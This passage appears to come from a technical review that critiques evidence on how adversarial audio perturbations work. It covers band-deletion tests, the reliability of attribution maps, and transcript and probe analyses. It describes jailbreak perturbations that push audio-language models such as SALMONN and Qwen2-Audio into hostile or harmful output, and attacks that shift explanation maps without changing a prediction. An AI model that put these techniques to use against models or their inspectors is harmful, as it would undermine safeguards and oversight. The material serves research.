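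The claim about 1 to 8 kHz is harder to trace. Chen and colleagues say that *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) used attention in the audio encoder to identify this broad region as important to jailbreaks that work across many requests. In the paper's first version, from February 2025, the region is instead one of four ranges that Gupta and colleagues filtered out during the search to make the perturbation harder to notice. They revised the paper that July.

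Another of the four ranges was 40 to 20,000 Hz. Their recordings had a sampling rate of 16 kHz and therefore contained nothing above 8 kHz, so this filter should have left only frequencies below 40 Hz. Yet on one clip the restricted attack succeeded on 36.7% of prompts, compared with 33.3% for the unrestricted one. If the filter worked as described, that attack did not need frequencies between 1 and 8 kHz. This is surprising enough that the frequencies in the final recording need to be checked, and the first version does not report such a check.

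Other papers infer which frequencies matter from where a perturbation's energy is concentrated. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) found the most energy between 7 and 8 kHz in attacks on a model that identifies speakers, and took this to mean that high frequencies strongly affect the model. *AudioFool* (2023) reports peaks near 500 and 1,000 Hz for an attack on speech recognition and notes that they coincide with peaks of the human voice. These results do not conflict, because the two attacks differ in target and method. But the amount of energy in a band does not show why the optimiser put it there. The model may be sensitive in that band, the attack's constraints may leave room there, or changes there may have little effect and so need to be large.

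### Removal tests on speech recognisers

Nobody appears to have published an audit like this for a plain speech recogniser, deleting parts of the perturbation δ alone and controlling for energy and shape. The closest studies either alter the whole recording or restrict the attack from the start.

Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, added noise instead of deleting anything. They took 1,672 adversarial clips made with the attack of Alzantot and colleagues on a classifier of single spoken words, and raised the noise in one frequency band until the classifier's label changed. An adversarial label should give way at a lower noise level than a correct one. With a threshold learned from other clips, this detected the following shares of adversarial clips:

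| Band filled with noise | Adversarial clips detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 92.5% | 88.3% |
| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 91.5% | 82.0% |

Adding noise to any of the four bands disrupted most of the attacks, which resembles the result for Qwen2-Audio. Rajaratnam and Kalita state that adversarial noise is not localised in any particular band. Their results are compatible with this but do not prove it, because the added noise covers the speech as well as the perturbation, and it can change a label without affecting whatever made the attack work.

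*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* describes attacks on DeepSpeech with perturbations confined to 1 to 4 kHz, a range chosen because it caused less distortion. These attacks could succeed, so an attacker can make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase without perturbing frequencies below 1 kHz or above 4 kHz. Like the pilot's results with random halves of the spectrum on Qwen2-Audio, this finding applies to attacks designed for a restricted range. It doesn't show which parts of an unrestricted perturbation are necessary.

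Deleting time segments of δ would be at least as useful in studying a recogniser, because it could show which segments produce which words, but the available evidence again comes from audio-language models. Gupta and colleagues silenced short segments of nine jailbreak recordings for the model SALMONN, which lowered the average success rate from 30.0% to 22.8%. A filter that kept only a middle range of frequencies raised the success rate by 1.5 points, less than one of the 60 prompts they used. These attacks were far less fragile than the one that Chen and colleagues studied, perhaps because they aimed to produce hostile language in general rather than compliance with one specific request. The edits also altered the original sound as well as δ, and the effect of the silences ranged from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 5.

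*Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) reports that attacks on three audio-language models stayed strong when they altered only a small part of the audio. A recogniser would allow a finer test than either of these experiments, because each deletion would produce a new transcript. If silencing δ for a fifth of a second restored one original word and left the rest of the attacker's sentence intact, that stretch would be linked to that word. If the whole sentence were lost instead, much as most of the jailbreaks failed after losing one band, the perturbation could not be divided into parts that each account for a different word.

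## Attribution maps and how far they can be trusted

Deletion tests are slow because the model must run again each time a researcher removes part of δ. An attribution map scores all parts of the input at once, and the fastest methods need only one backward pass through the network. But the common methods measure different things and can score the same sound differently.

### Four ways to score a piece of sound

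Let S be the model's score for one output, such as the probability of the letter "e", and let xᵢ be one input value, such as the energy in one band of one frame. A saliency map uses the size of the gradient:

Aᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

This measures how strongly S would react to a small change in xᵢ, whether xᵢ itself is large or small.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up S itself. The calculation starts at the output and splits the score among the units one layer down, then splits each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the input. If unit u sends the signal z_vu to unit v (u's activation times the connecting weight), its relevance is

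R_u = Σ_v (z_vu / Σ_u′ z_vu′) · R_v

so unit v passes its relevance down in proportion to the signals that came in. Practical versions add a small term to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players according to their contributions. Here the players are parts of the input. Start with none of them, add them one at a time in random order, and note how much S changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change:

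φᵢ = mean over all orders of [S(earlier parts and i) − S(earlier parts)]

A part of the audio that has not yet been added still needs some value, so the researcher has to choose a stand-in, such as silence or a typical frame.

LIME also switches parts off, but in random combinations. It then fits a linear model to the results:

g(z) = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off, and the weights wᵢ are the scores. Combinations close to the full recording usually count for more in the fit.

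A model with three inputs is enough to make these methods disagree. Suppose a, b and c are the energies in three bands, and

S = 4a + max(0, b − c), with a = 0.25, b = 2 and c = 1

so that S = 1 + 1 = 2. The table uses zero as the stand-in and gives all eight on/off combinations equal weight in the LIME fit. The last column shows how far S falls when only that input goes to zero.

| Input | Saliency | Relevance propagation | Shapley value | LIME | Single deletion |
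| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Saliency ranks a first because S is steepest in that direction. Relevance propagation, Shapley values and LIME rank b first, and single deletion ties a and b. Saliency also gives b and c the same score, even though c lowers S, because taking the absolute value discards the sign. All the columns are calculated correctly, but they differ because "how much did this part contribute?" has several reasonable meanings when the effect of one part (here b) depends on another (c).

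### Three maps of DeepSpeech

*Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) adapted saliency maps, relevance propagation and Shapley values to DeepSpeech. To choose among 28 symbols for each frame of audio, the paper's version of the recogniser receives 26 cepstral coefficients from that frame and from each of the nine frames before and after it. A map scores each of these 19 × 26 = 494 inputs. Exact Shapley values would require every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets has 149 digits, so the researchers estimated the values from random samples.

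On 360 unaltered recordings from Common Voice, the three methods highlighted different parts of the same input. Saliency peaked at the lowest coefficients and at some of the highest, and was low between about the fifth and the twentieth. Relevance propagation assigned most of its scores to the lowest ten coefficients. The Shapley values were spread evenly over all coefficients and frames, but differed clearly between frames that produced a letter and frames that produced only a space.

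Some of this disagreement follows from the methods' definitions. Saliency ignores the size of a coefficient, while relevance propagation takes it into account, which is also why they differed on the three-input model. The Shapley result probably depends on the stand-in, and a different one might produce a quite different map of the same decision. Markert and colleagues used the median of frames that contained letters, and they suspect that this choice produced both the evenness and the contrast between letters and spaces.

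Both gradient-based methods gave higher scores to the current frame and the few after it than to earlier ones. Markert and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepSpeech's recurrent network already carries information about the past, so later frames add more new information. This is plausible, and one could test it by deleting earlier and later frames in turn.

They prefer relevance propagation because it is fast and detailed, but a fast, detailed map can still be wrong. They base their description of the disagreement on plots of one sentence, which they say are typical of the dataset, and do not measure how large the disagreement is.

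### Larger scores on adversarial recordings

Markert and colleagues then applied the methods to adversarial recordings made with the attacks of Carlini and Wagner and of Qin and colleagues. The scores were generally larger than for unaltered speech. The increase was strongest at the highest coefficients with the gradient-based methods and appeared mainly in the opening frames with Shapley values. The researchers explain the Shapley result by suggesting that the perturbation fills the silence at the start of a clip.

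Each cepstral coefficient is a weighted sum over all the frequency bands of a frame. Low-numbered coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and high-numbered ones describe fine ripples between neighbouring bands. A high score at the 26th coefficient therefore does not identify any particular frequency, so it neither supports nor contradicts claims about the bands near 8 kHz.

The larger saliency scores accompany the attack but don't show how it works. They could arise simply because the model is less certain of its output. Suppose the model gives one of two possible letters probability p. The slope of p with respect to the difference between the two letters' raw scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.001 when p = 0.999 and 0.24 when p = 0.6. The saliency map would therefore be 240 times as strong in the second case, even if the raw scores were equally sensitive to the sound in both.

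Carlini and Wagner's perturbations only just produce the target phrase, so DeepSpeech probably scores many of its letters only slightly above the alternatives. Larger gradients might therefore reflect only how close those scores are. The right comparison would be with noisy, non-adversarial speech for which DeepSpeech's scores are equally close, but Markert and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report a control with random noise at the level of δ, which would be useful because it too would fill the opening silence.

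They describe the differences as clear and believe a detector could use them, but they don't report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, or how many adversarial recordings they examined. Even a reliable detector built on these scores would not explain why the clip about the big table was transcribed as Dickens.

### Adversarial examples as a test of LIME

Checking an attribution map requires knowing which parts of the input caused the model's decision, and for a trained network this is usually unknown. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, used adversarial examples to address this problem. If adding a perturbation changes the model's decision, the cause of the change must lie in the perturbation, which the researchers have as a separate signal.

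Their model was a convolutional network that detects singing in music excerpts about 1.6 seconds long. It was trained on part of a collection of 93 songs and was wrong on about 11.5% of the test material. The researchers attacked it by altering either the waveform or the spectrogram itself. For each of the 16 test songs, they picked ten attacks that made the network miss singing and ten that made it detect singing that was not there.

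They cut each spectrogram into 20 rectangles, five in time by four in frequency, and ran LIME with 8,192 random combinations of rectangles per excerpt. They then added only the parts of the perturbation in LIME's three top-scored rectangles to the clean excerpt and checked whether the decision still changed. They repeated the test with every rectangle that had a positive LIME score, and again with the same number of rectangles where the perturbation was strongest.

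| Attack | LIME's top three | All with a positive LIME score | Same number, where δ is strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waveform, to "singing" | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Waveform, to "no singing" | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram, to "singing" | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectrogram, to "no singing" | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Each figure is the share of excerpts for which the partial perturbation was enough to change the decision. In every row, choosing by strength beat choosing by LIME score. Choosing by strength requires δ, so it isn't possible with only the altered recording, but an investigator who has δ should at least do this before consulting a map.

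For some excerpts, perhaps no three rectangles could change the classifier's prediction, so LIME could not have succeeded. Praher and colleagues therefore took excerpts where one rectangle of the perturbation was enough to change it, added only that rectangle, and ran LIME again. Overall, LIME ranked the altered rectangle first in fewer than half of the cases. Guessing would succeed in 5%, so the map may have contained some information, but not enough to rely on for a single recording.

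LIME has one built-in warning sign, the fidelity score, which measures how well the linear model fits the network's outputs. The score is 0.93 out of 1 for the three-input example above. But a linear model can fit well and still give the wrong part the largest weight. In this test, fidelity was on average only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

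LIME did well on an easier task. The researchers drew conspicuous shapes on a spectrogram until the network detected singing, and LIME's top three rectangles covered the drawings. This test alone would have suggested that the method worked, and evaluations of explanations often go no further.

LIME may still have described the network accurately despite these low rates. To switch a rectangle off, the researchers replaced everything in it with an average value, which removed the music along with the perturbation. The scores therefore describe which parts of x + δ support the decision, and some of that support may come from the music. A rectangle without any perturbation could deserve a high score. But the low rates do show that LIME's map of an altered recording is a poor guide to what the alteration did, which is what anyone studying an attack wants to know.

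Results on images depend on the design of the test. LIME looked better in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which confined each attack to one region of a picture. It located that region better than two gradient-based methods did. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues object in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022) that a compact region favours methods that score compact patches. They extended the singing study to several image classifiers and more methods, spreading the perturbations over all or part of the picture. The methods often missed the regions that mattered most.

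### Phonemes with known positions

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested explanations of a phoneme recogniser on speech from TIMIT. TIMIT is a collection of recorded sentences in which linguists have marked where each phoneme, or single speech sound, begins and ends. The researchers trained the recogniser with the Kaldi toolkit and explained its output for one sentence spoken by all 630 speakers. For each phoneme in the output, they silenced random segments of the recording, noted whether the phoneme remained, and fitted LIME's linear model to the results. A good explanation should rank the segment that contains the phoneme near the top.

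The study compared ordinary LIME with two versions that silence only segments close to one another. One version uses the linguists' segments, which last 78 ms on average, and the other cuts the recording into equal slices of 70 ms.

| Method | Right segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| Local silencing, linguists' segments | 49% | 76% | 83% |
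| Local silencing, 70 ms slices | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random ranking | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |

All three versions did far better than chance, so the maps carried information about where the phonemes were. The headline result, 96% in the top three, overstates their accuracy, though, because the researchers counted either slice as correct when a phoneme straddled two of the equal slices. They reported that nearly 40% of phonemes did so, whereas Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification* (2025), says that every phoneme does. A simple calculation supports the thesis, since a 78 ms sound placed at random over 70 ms slices touches 1 + 78/70 ≈ 2.1 of them on average. The version with the linguists' segments has no such advantage, so its 49% and 76% are the safer figures.

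The linguists marked where each sound occurs, but the recogniser may use evidence from elsewhere in the audio. In an example from the thesis, silencing an "s" made the recogniser misidentify the "d" next to it. A map that scores the "s" highly for that "d" could describe the model accurately, yet the test would count it as a mistake.

The same test is impossible on an adversarial recording. If a clip about a big table is transcribed as text from *A Tale of Two Cities*, nobody can mark where those words begin in the audio, because nobody spoke them. Success on phonemes suggests that masking methods can locate ordinary speech sounds, but it is weak evidence that they can locate what causes a false transcription.

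Wu's thesis has no known correct explanations for full transcripts, so it measures how much of a recording each explanation selects and how well explanations agree between recognisers. On 1,000 TIMIT recordings, using a test of whether the transcript kept its meaning, LIME selected 44% of the frames for Google's recogniser and 76% for both DeepSpeech and Sphinx, an older system. An explanation that includes three quarters of a recording does little to narrow down which parts mattered. Google's explanations had 84% agreement with those for Sphinx. If this is the share of Google's selected frames that also appear in the Sphinx explanation, it is only eight percentage points above what a random choice of 76% of the frames would give. Wu also notes that larger explanations tend to look more consistent.

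### Nine copies of one model

A measurement can also fail by giving different results each time. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) distinguish this problem of reliability from validity, which is whether the map highlights what the model uses. They fine-tuned the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% throughout, so the nine models for each task made nearly the same predictions.

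For each recording, the researchers took the top-scored fifth of the input in two copies and computed how much the two selections overlapped. Shuffled maps would overlap by about 20%. They tested saliency, LIME, single deletion and integrated gradients, which multiplies each input's distance from a stand-in x′ by the average slope along the way:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mean of ∂S/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

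Integrated gradients generally did best, but for most tasks the overlap stayed below 50%. LIME, applied to 10 ms pieces, was barely better than shuffling. Summing the scores over whole words did not help, although one would expect small random differences to average out.

One combination, silencing whole words in spoken commands, worked acceptably. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) made such a map by silencing each word of "Turn up the bedroom heat" in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For the location "bedroom", silencing the word "bedroom" lowered the probability by 0.997, and silencing "heat" lowered it by 0.323. For the action "increase", silencing "up" had the largest effect, a drop of 0.545. Across the whole test set, silencing the words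 that scored highest for the action lowered the model's confidence by 0.62 on average, against 0.29 for randomly scored words. This is a mild test, because the method had chosen those words by silencing them.

Shen and colleagues assume that nine copies with the same behaviour use the same evidence. This may be false, and the maps could then differ because the models themselves differ. The copies agreed much less on recordings that at least one of them got wrong, scoring between 0.36 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Adversarial recordings are designed to cause errors, so their maps may vary between copies even more than maps of ordinary speech, though nobody in these studies measured this.

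Word-sized pieces are also a poor fit for adversarial recordings. They suit commands because the evidence for "bedroom" lies mostly in the word "bedroom". In an attacked clip, the words in the output need not line up with the boundaries of the spoken words. The maps were repeatable in only one setting, and that setting relies on an alignment that the attack destroys.

*Explainable detection of machine generated music and early systematic evaluation* proposes a partial remedy for unstable maps, which is to keep only the regions of a spectrogram that several attribution methods score highly. This removes quirks of any single method, but methods that use the same gradients or the same stand-in can share a mistake.

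### Moving the map without changing the answer

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, from June 2026, studies how to make attribution maps wrong on purpose, whereas the errors and instability described so far were accidental. The researchers attacked three models that distinguish real songs from AI-generated ones: the convolutional network VGGish and the attention-based networks AST and SpecTTTra. They produced maps for 100 randomly chosen recordings with relevance propagation and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer to highlight coarse regions.

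Of the three attacks, a plain gradient attack only tried to make the new map unlike the old one. X-Shift tried to move the highest scores to an irrelevant region that the attacker had chosen. The researchers' own attack minimised a sum of three terms:

loss = similarity of the two maps + λ₁ · sound above the masking threshold + λ₂ · penalty for changing the prediction

The table gives median sound quality on two automatic measures, PESQ (up to 4.5) and ViSQOL (up to 5), where higher is better.

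| Model | Masked attack | X-Shift | Plain gradient attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AST | 4.06 / 4.64 | 3.87 / 4.46 | 2.77 / 3.80 |
| SpecTTTra | 3.77 / 4.15 | 3.74 / 4.48 | 2.76 / 3.79 |
| VGGish | 4.43 / 4.89 | 3.78 / 4.31 | 2.84 / 3.86 |

By these measures, the masked attack damaged the sound far less than the plain one, although X-Shift had the higher ViSQOL score on SpecTTTra. The study included no listening test, so the claim that the attack is inaudible is inferred from the masking model and the quality scores.

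The size of the shift is harder to pin down. For each recording, the researchers computed

fragility = (1 − (C + T)/2) · K · Q

where C is the cosine similarity of the two maps, T is the overlap of their highest-scored parts, K is 1 if the prediction stayed the same and 0 if it did not, and Q is the sound quality from 0 to 1. With C = 0.4, T = 0.2 and Q = 0.9, an unchanged prediction would give 0.63. But the paper reports ranks, not typical values of C and T. Among the nine combinations of model and attack, where rank 1 is the easiest to manipulate, AST averaged 3.0, VGGish 4.2 and SpecTTTra 7.8. The attacks differed less, from 4.2 for the masked attack to 5.8 for X-Shift. The paper's average maps look visibly more diffuse after the attacks, which shows that the shift was real, without showing how much of a typical map survived.

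Maps moved the most for dense rock and electronic tracks and the least for sparse classical and acoustic pieces with many silences. The researchers think that dense music leaves more room under the masking threshold, which fits how masking works in ordinary attacks. They report no comparison with random noise of the same level, which might have produced some of the same shift.

A map can move while the output stays put because the two depend on different properties of the network. The output is the height of a function and the gradient is its slope. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* gives the change in a gradient map as

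change in map ≈ H · Δx

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the function curves. In a linear model H is zero and the map can't move. In a curved one it can move a great deal. Take f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(100x). The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + cos(100x), which swings between 0 and 2. Moving x from 0 to 0.031 takes the slope from its maximum to almost nothing, while the output rises by only 0.031.

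Markert and colleagues compared the maps of clean clips with those of adversarially altered ones. Part of any difference between two such maps may relate to the changed transcript, and part may be a side effect of curvature that had no influence on the transcript. The comparison alone does not separate them. An attacker who expected someone to inspect the map could also add a term to the loss to steer it, although the 2026 study tested this on music classifiers, not speech recognisers.

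### Using a map to choose what to test

The best argument for attribution is that it can take little computation. One backward pass gives all 494 of DeepSpeech's scores for a letter, whereas deleting the inputs one by one would take 494 runs. A gradient map is therefore a reasonable way to choose which few deletions to try first, and in Chen and colleagues' audit of a jailbreak, a gradient ranking of frequency bands closely matched the ranking from deletions. Some attribution methods take much more computation. LIME, for example, needed 8,192 runs for each 1.6-second excerpt of music. With any method, deletions are still needed to check the map, because the map itself doesn't show whether it is reliable.

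A better choice of stand-in would also help. The studies above used silence, averages or medians, so their maps explain the whole recording. To explain the perturbation, a researcher could use integrated gradients with the clean recording x as the stand-in and x + δ as the input. The scores would then be zero wherever δ is zero, and their sum would be

Σ Aᵢ = S(x + δ) − S(x)

which is exactly the change that needs explaining. None of these studies did this for adversarial speech, and it would take little extra work.

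An attribution map has to divide an effect among parts of the input, but the effect may not be divisible. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 77% of the time, but only when all eight of its frequency bands are present. Shapley values would give each band an equal share of between nine and ten percentage points, which would suggest eight modest, separate contributions. But every band would be necessary and none sufficient, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found on Qwen2-Audio.

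Of the three questions about an attack, an attribution map mainly helps answer why this particular δ produces this particular text. It can identify moments and frequencies that may be responsible for each word of the output, which researchers can then test by editing δ. It reveals almost nothing about why such perturbations exist at all, because that depends on training and data, and a map covers only one input to one trained model.

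An attribution map of the input does not show the steps inside the network. Relevance propagation does compute a number for every hidden unit as it works back from the output to the input, but those numbers come from its rule for dividing up relevance. The method does not involve changing a unit's activity to test whether the transcript depends on it.

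## What transcripts and internal activations show

Researchers have studied the values inside audio models indirectly, by having a speech recogniser transcribe the perturbed recording and treating the text as a description of what the perturbation contains. They have also studied the values directly, by reading them or by changing them and observing the output.

### Noise that Whisper transcribes as hostile speech

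Gupta and colleagues studied the audio-language model SALMONN indirectly, through its two encoders, whose output people can read. One is Whisper's encoder, which normally feeds a decoder that transcribes speech. The other, BEATs, normally assigns labels such as "music" or "static" to sounds. SALMONN combines the values from both into vectors for its language model. In 178 optimisation runs, they searched for sounds that made the model produce hostile text, mostly by altering one of five short clips. As each search progressed, they recorded Whisper's transcript and the five most likely BEATs labels.

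The table follows two clips through a search that put no limit on the size of the perturbation. Offensive wording is paraphrased.

| Rounds of search | Song with piano and a singer | Boy asking a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The words "Perfect Love" | What is the highest mountain in the world? |
| 10 | The speaker would like to get angry with a man | The same question, with "hardest" for "highest" |
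| 100 | The speaker calls himself a bigot | Food is the hottest mountain |
| 250 | Garbled text with an insult | Food is hate that is mounting in the world |
| 500 | The speaker insults himself and another man | Humans are hate that is mounting in the world |
| 1,000 | "I'm thinking about it", repeated | Humans are hay that is mounting in the wall |

Many of the other transcripts also began with "I". Gupta and colleagues conclude that the most effective perturbations contain hostile first-person speech that people cannot make out, and that this speech gives the model a hostile persona to continue. They noticed that jumps in the success rate sometimes coincided with especially unpleasant transcripts.

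One of their results fits this reading well. They made a one-second burst of noise that worked with many prompts, and the model gave hostile output even when the noise was paired with 14 of 24 harmless ones. A perturbation that only switched off refusals would not do that, because harmless prompts give the model nothing to refuse. The noise seems to have pushed the model towards hostility.

The table gives weaker support. In the transcripts, words in the boy's question changed to similar-sounding ones, from "mountain" to "mounting" and from "hate" to "hay", which looks more like distorted speech than a hidden message. The question never turned into first-person speech. When Gupta and colleagues compared search lengths for the song, the attack was most effective after 1,000 rounds, although by then the transcript in the table was harmless.

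The sound labels are also less informative than they seem. The paper reports that "speech" always ended up among the top labels, but four of the five clips contain a person talking, so the label is expected for those. The song is better evidence because "speech" appeared among its top three labels only at the end, although the song also contains a voice. The burst of noise is better still because it had no voice in it to begin with.

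A fluent transcript does not even show that the recogniser represents the sound as speech. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) collected 400 recordings without speech, focusing on ones that Whisper nevertheless transcribed as coherent words. A simple classifier could tell these from 400 speech recordings using the values inside Whisper's decoder. It made no mistakes in layers 10 to 28, so Whisper's internal values can mark a sound as non-speech even when Whisper transcribes it as sentences. Running the same classifier on the noise from SALMONN would show whether it classifies that noise as speech.

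### Attacks that leave the transcript alone

Gupta and colleagues also limited the perturbations so that people would not notice them. With this limit, Whisper transcribed the clips correctly throughout the search, and the labels stayed the same. The attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of harmful prompts.

The lower end of that range means little, because random noise that nobody had optimised succeeded on 8%. With 60 prompts, 8% is about five successes, so the true rate for random noise could be anywhere from 4% to 18%. But 40% is 24 successes, which is well above it. (Elsewhere the paper reports up to 57% for a perturbation it considers inaudible. It reports no listening test.)

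This limits the first finding. Some attacks worked without hostile speech in the signal, so a hostile transcript is not necessary for an attack to succeed. Loud perturbations might still act through something like speech while quiet ones act in another way, but then the transcripts would explain only the loud ones, and the quiet ones are harder to explain.

The transcript also cannot be a cause in the literal sense, because SALMONN's language model never receives it. The two outputs branch off from the same encoder:

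sound → Whisper encoder → Whisper decoder → transcript

sound → Whisper encoder → connecting network → language model → answer

Both change when the encoder's values change, so they can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. The search is another common cause, because it favors anything that makes hostile sentences more likely in the answer, including encoder values that resemble those produced by hostile speech.

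Gupta and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the words in the hostile transcripts are enough to make SALMONN comply with harmful prompts. It would be easy to read the transcripts aloud in a clear voice, play the recordings to the model and count how often it complied. If the words were what mattered, clear speech should work at least as well as noise.

When the search started from random noise, the success rate passed 30% and the transcripts grew more negative. When it started from silence, the success rate never passed 10% and the transcript remained the single word "you". The paper suggests that a jailbreak needs some initial structure to work with. A simpler explanation is that Whisper's front end squares the magnitude of each frequency. The slope of a square is zero at zero, so a gradient search that starts from complete silence has no direction to follow.

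Transcripts of other jailbreaks show a different pattern. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) perturbed spoken harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio and had Whisper transcribe them. Whisper got 6% to 17% of the words wrong, depending on the topic, and the errors fell disproportionately on the sensitive words. In one request, it transcribed the name of a weapon as "van". This suggests that the perturbation hides the word that would trigger a refusal. But Whisper transcribed at least one of the printed examples correctly, and Qwen2-Audio's printed answers still name the forbidden subject, so the model probably still recognised it. The answers are not conclusive evidence, though, because the attackers optimised for an agreeing first sentence, which may itself restate the subject.

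### What the decoder expects to come next

Part of any transcript comes from the decoder's expectations about wording rather than from the sound. Suppose a recogniser must choose between words A and B. An ideal listener would combine the two kinds of evidence like this:

log [P(A | sound, context) / P(B | sound, context)] = log [P(sound | A) / P(sound | B)] + log [P(A | context) / P(B | context)]

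The first term on the right is the evidence from the sound and the second is the expectation. Suppose the context makes "rice" 100 times more likely than "lice" after "white", and clear speech favours "lice" by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for "lice", which is correct. If a perturbation weakens the evidence from the sound to 50 to 1, the combined odds become 2 to 1 for "rice", even though the sound still favours "lice". Whisper learns one combined probability and does not compute the two terms separately, but it makes errors of this kind.

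Glazer and colleagues synthesised speech for 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds much like an expected one, such as "lice" in "white lice". Whisper transcribed the expected word instead in 153 cases, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. The recordings contained no adversarial perturbations, so expectation alone can override clear sound.

An attacker could benefit from this. Once the decoder has produced the first words of a fluent target sentence, it assigns higher probability to the rest, so the perturbation doesn't have to change its predictions as much. If so, a fluent sentence should need a quieter perturbation than the same words in random order. This would be simple to test on Whisper.

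Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, studied how an attacker can use expectations about language. Their attack is designed to cause errors in the transcript of live speech. Because the attacker has heard only the beginning of a sentence, a language model predicts how it will continue, and a trained network uses the prediction to shape the perturbation. The target was a version of wav2vec 2.0 that assigns letters to frames without a text decoder. At the attack's best setting, the share of wrong words rose from 2% to 35.6%. When the same network was given no text, the share reached 15.2%.

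It would be natural to conclude that the attack works because it anticipates the words, but a further test counts against that. Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the speech to come. Over the four settings without a time delay, the averages were:

| Text available to the attacking network | Wrong words |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% |
| Words so far, and the actual next words | 17.9% |
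| Words so far, and a guess at the next words | 27.9% |

Using the actual words added about two points, while using a guess, which is often wrong, added twelve. So the benefit does not come from a correct forecast. It may come from having text of some kind during training, and a run with the guesses shuffled between recordings would help test this. Part of the benefit may also be luck, since the researchers trained each network once, and three alternative designs that used the same guesses scored between 21.8% and 28.3% at the best setting. With a short delay, the network without text did better than the one with text in one of eight settings.

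These results therefore provide little evidence about expectations inside the recogniser under attack. The closest evidence is that the same perturbations barely affected a small version of Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Xie and colleagues think that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound. But Whisper also differs from wav2vec in its training data and front end, and nobody varied these factors one at a time.

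A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, is possible on Whisper because its decoder uses both the sound and the earlier tokens. A researcher could keep the perturbed sound but force the decoder to begin with the original words instead of the attacker's. If the attacker's later words still appeared, the sound would be producing them; otherwise, the first few altered words must have led to the rest.

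### Probes and the difference between present and used

A probe tests whether a layer's values contain some piece of information. The researcher runs the model on many labelled recordings, saves the vector h at one layer, and trains a classifier on the saved vectors while the model stays fixed:

P(h) = Wh + b

Researchers keep the classifier linear because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself. If the linear classifier does well on new recordings, the activations contain the information in a form that one linear step can extract.

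Glazer and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's largest version, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. Accuracy in identifying the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% at the first encoder layer to 94.6% at layer 25. Accuracy in identifying whether a recording came from the clean or the difficult part of a speech collection rose from 58.4% to 90.0% at layer 27. A third probe, on the decoder, separated Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones with about 93% accuracy. The accuracy for recognising accents is less certain, because the paper reports 97.0% at layer 22 in the text but 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25 in a table.

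Only results on new recordings show whether a probe works. The probe for bad transcripts was trained on about 250 examples, each a vector of more than a thousand numbers. When each vector has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, and in several layers this probe fit its training data perfectly.

The speech probe showed that information about whether a sound was speech was readily available in Whisper's activations, but this did not stop Whisper from transcribing other sounds as words. Similarly, a probe that separated adversarial from clean recordings might be good at detecting attacks, but it could be relying on a side effect of the perturbation that doesn't affect the transcript.

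### Reading a layer as if it were the last

A probe needs labels that the researcher has chosen in advance. Another family of methods turns a middle layer's values into text with the model's own output machinery. In the decoder, this method is called the logit lens. Normally the model multiplies its final vector by a matrix E, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector r at an earlier layer ℓ:

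z_ℓ = E · r_ℓ

The highest-scoring token at a given layer is the one the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Glazer and colleagues found that in Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the probability of the final output token stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply. From about layer 25, the other top-ranked tokens also sounded more like the final one.

One could follow the original word and the attacker's word through the layers on an adversarial clip and note where the attacker's word overtakes the original. This would not explain the change, since its cause may lie much earlier, in the encoder.

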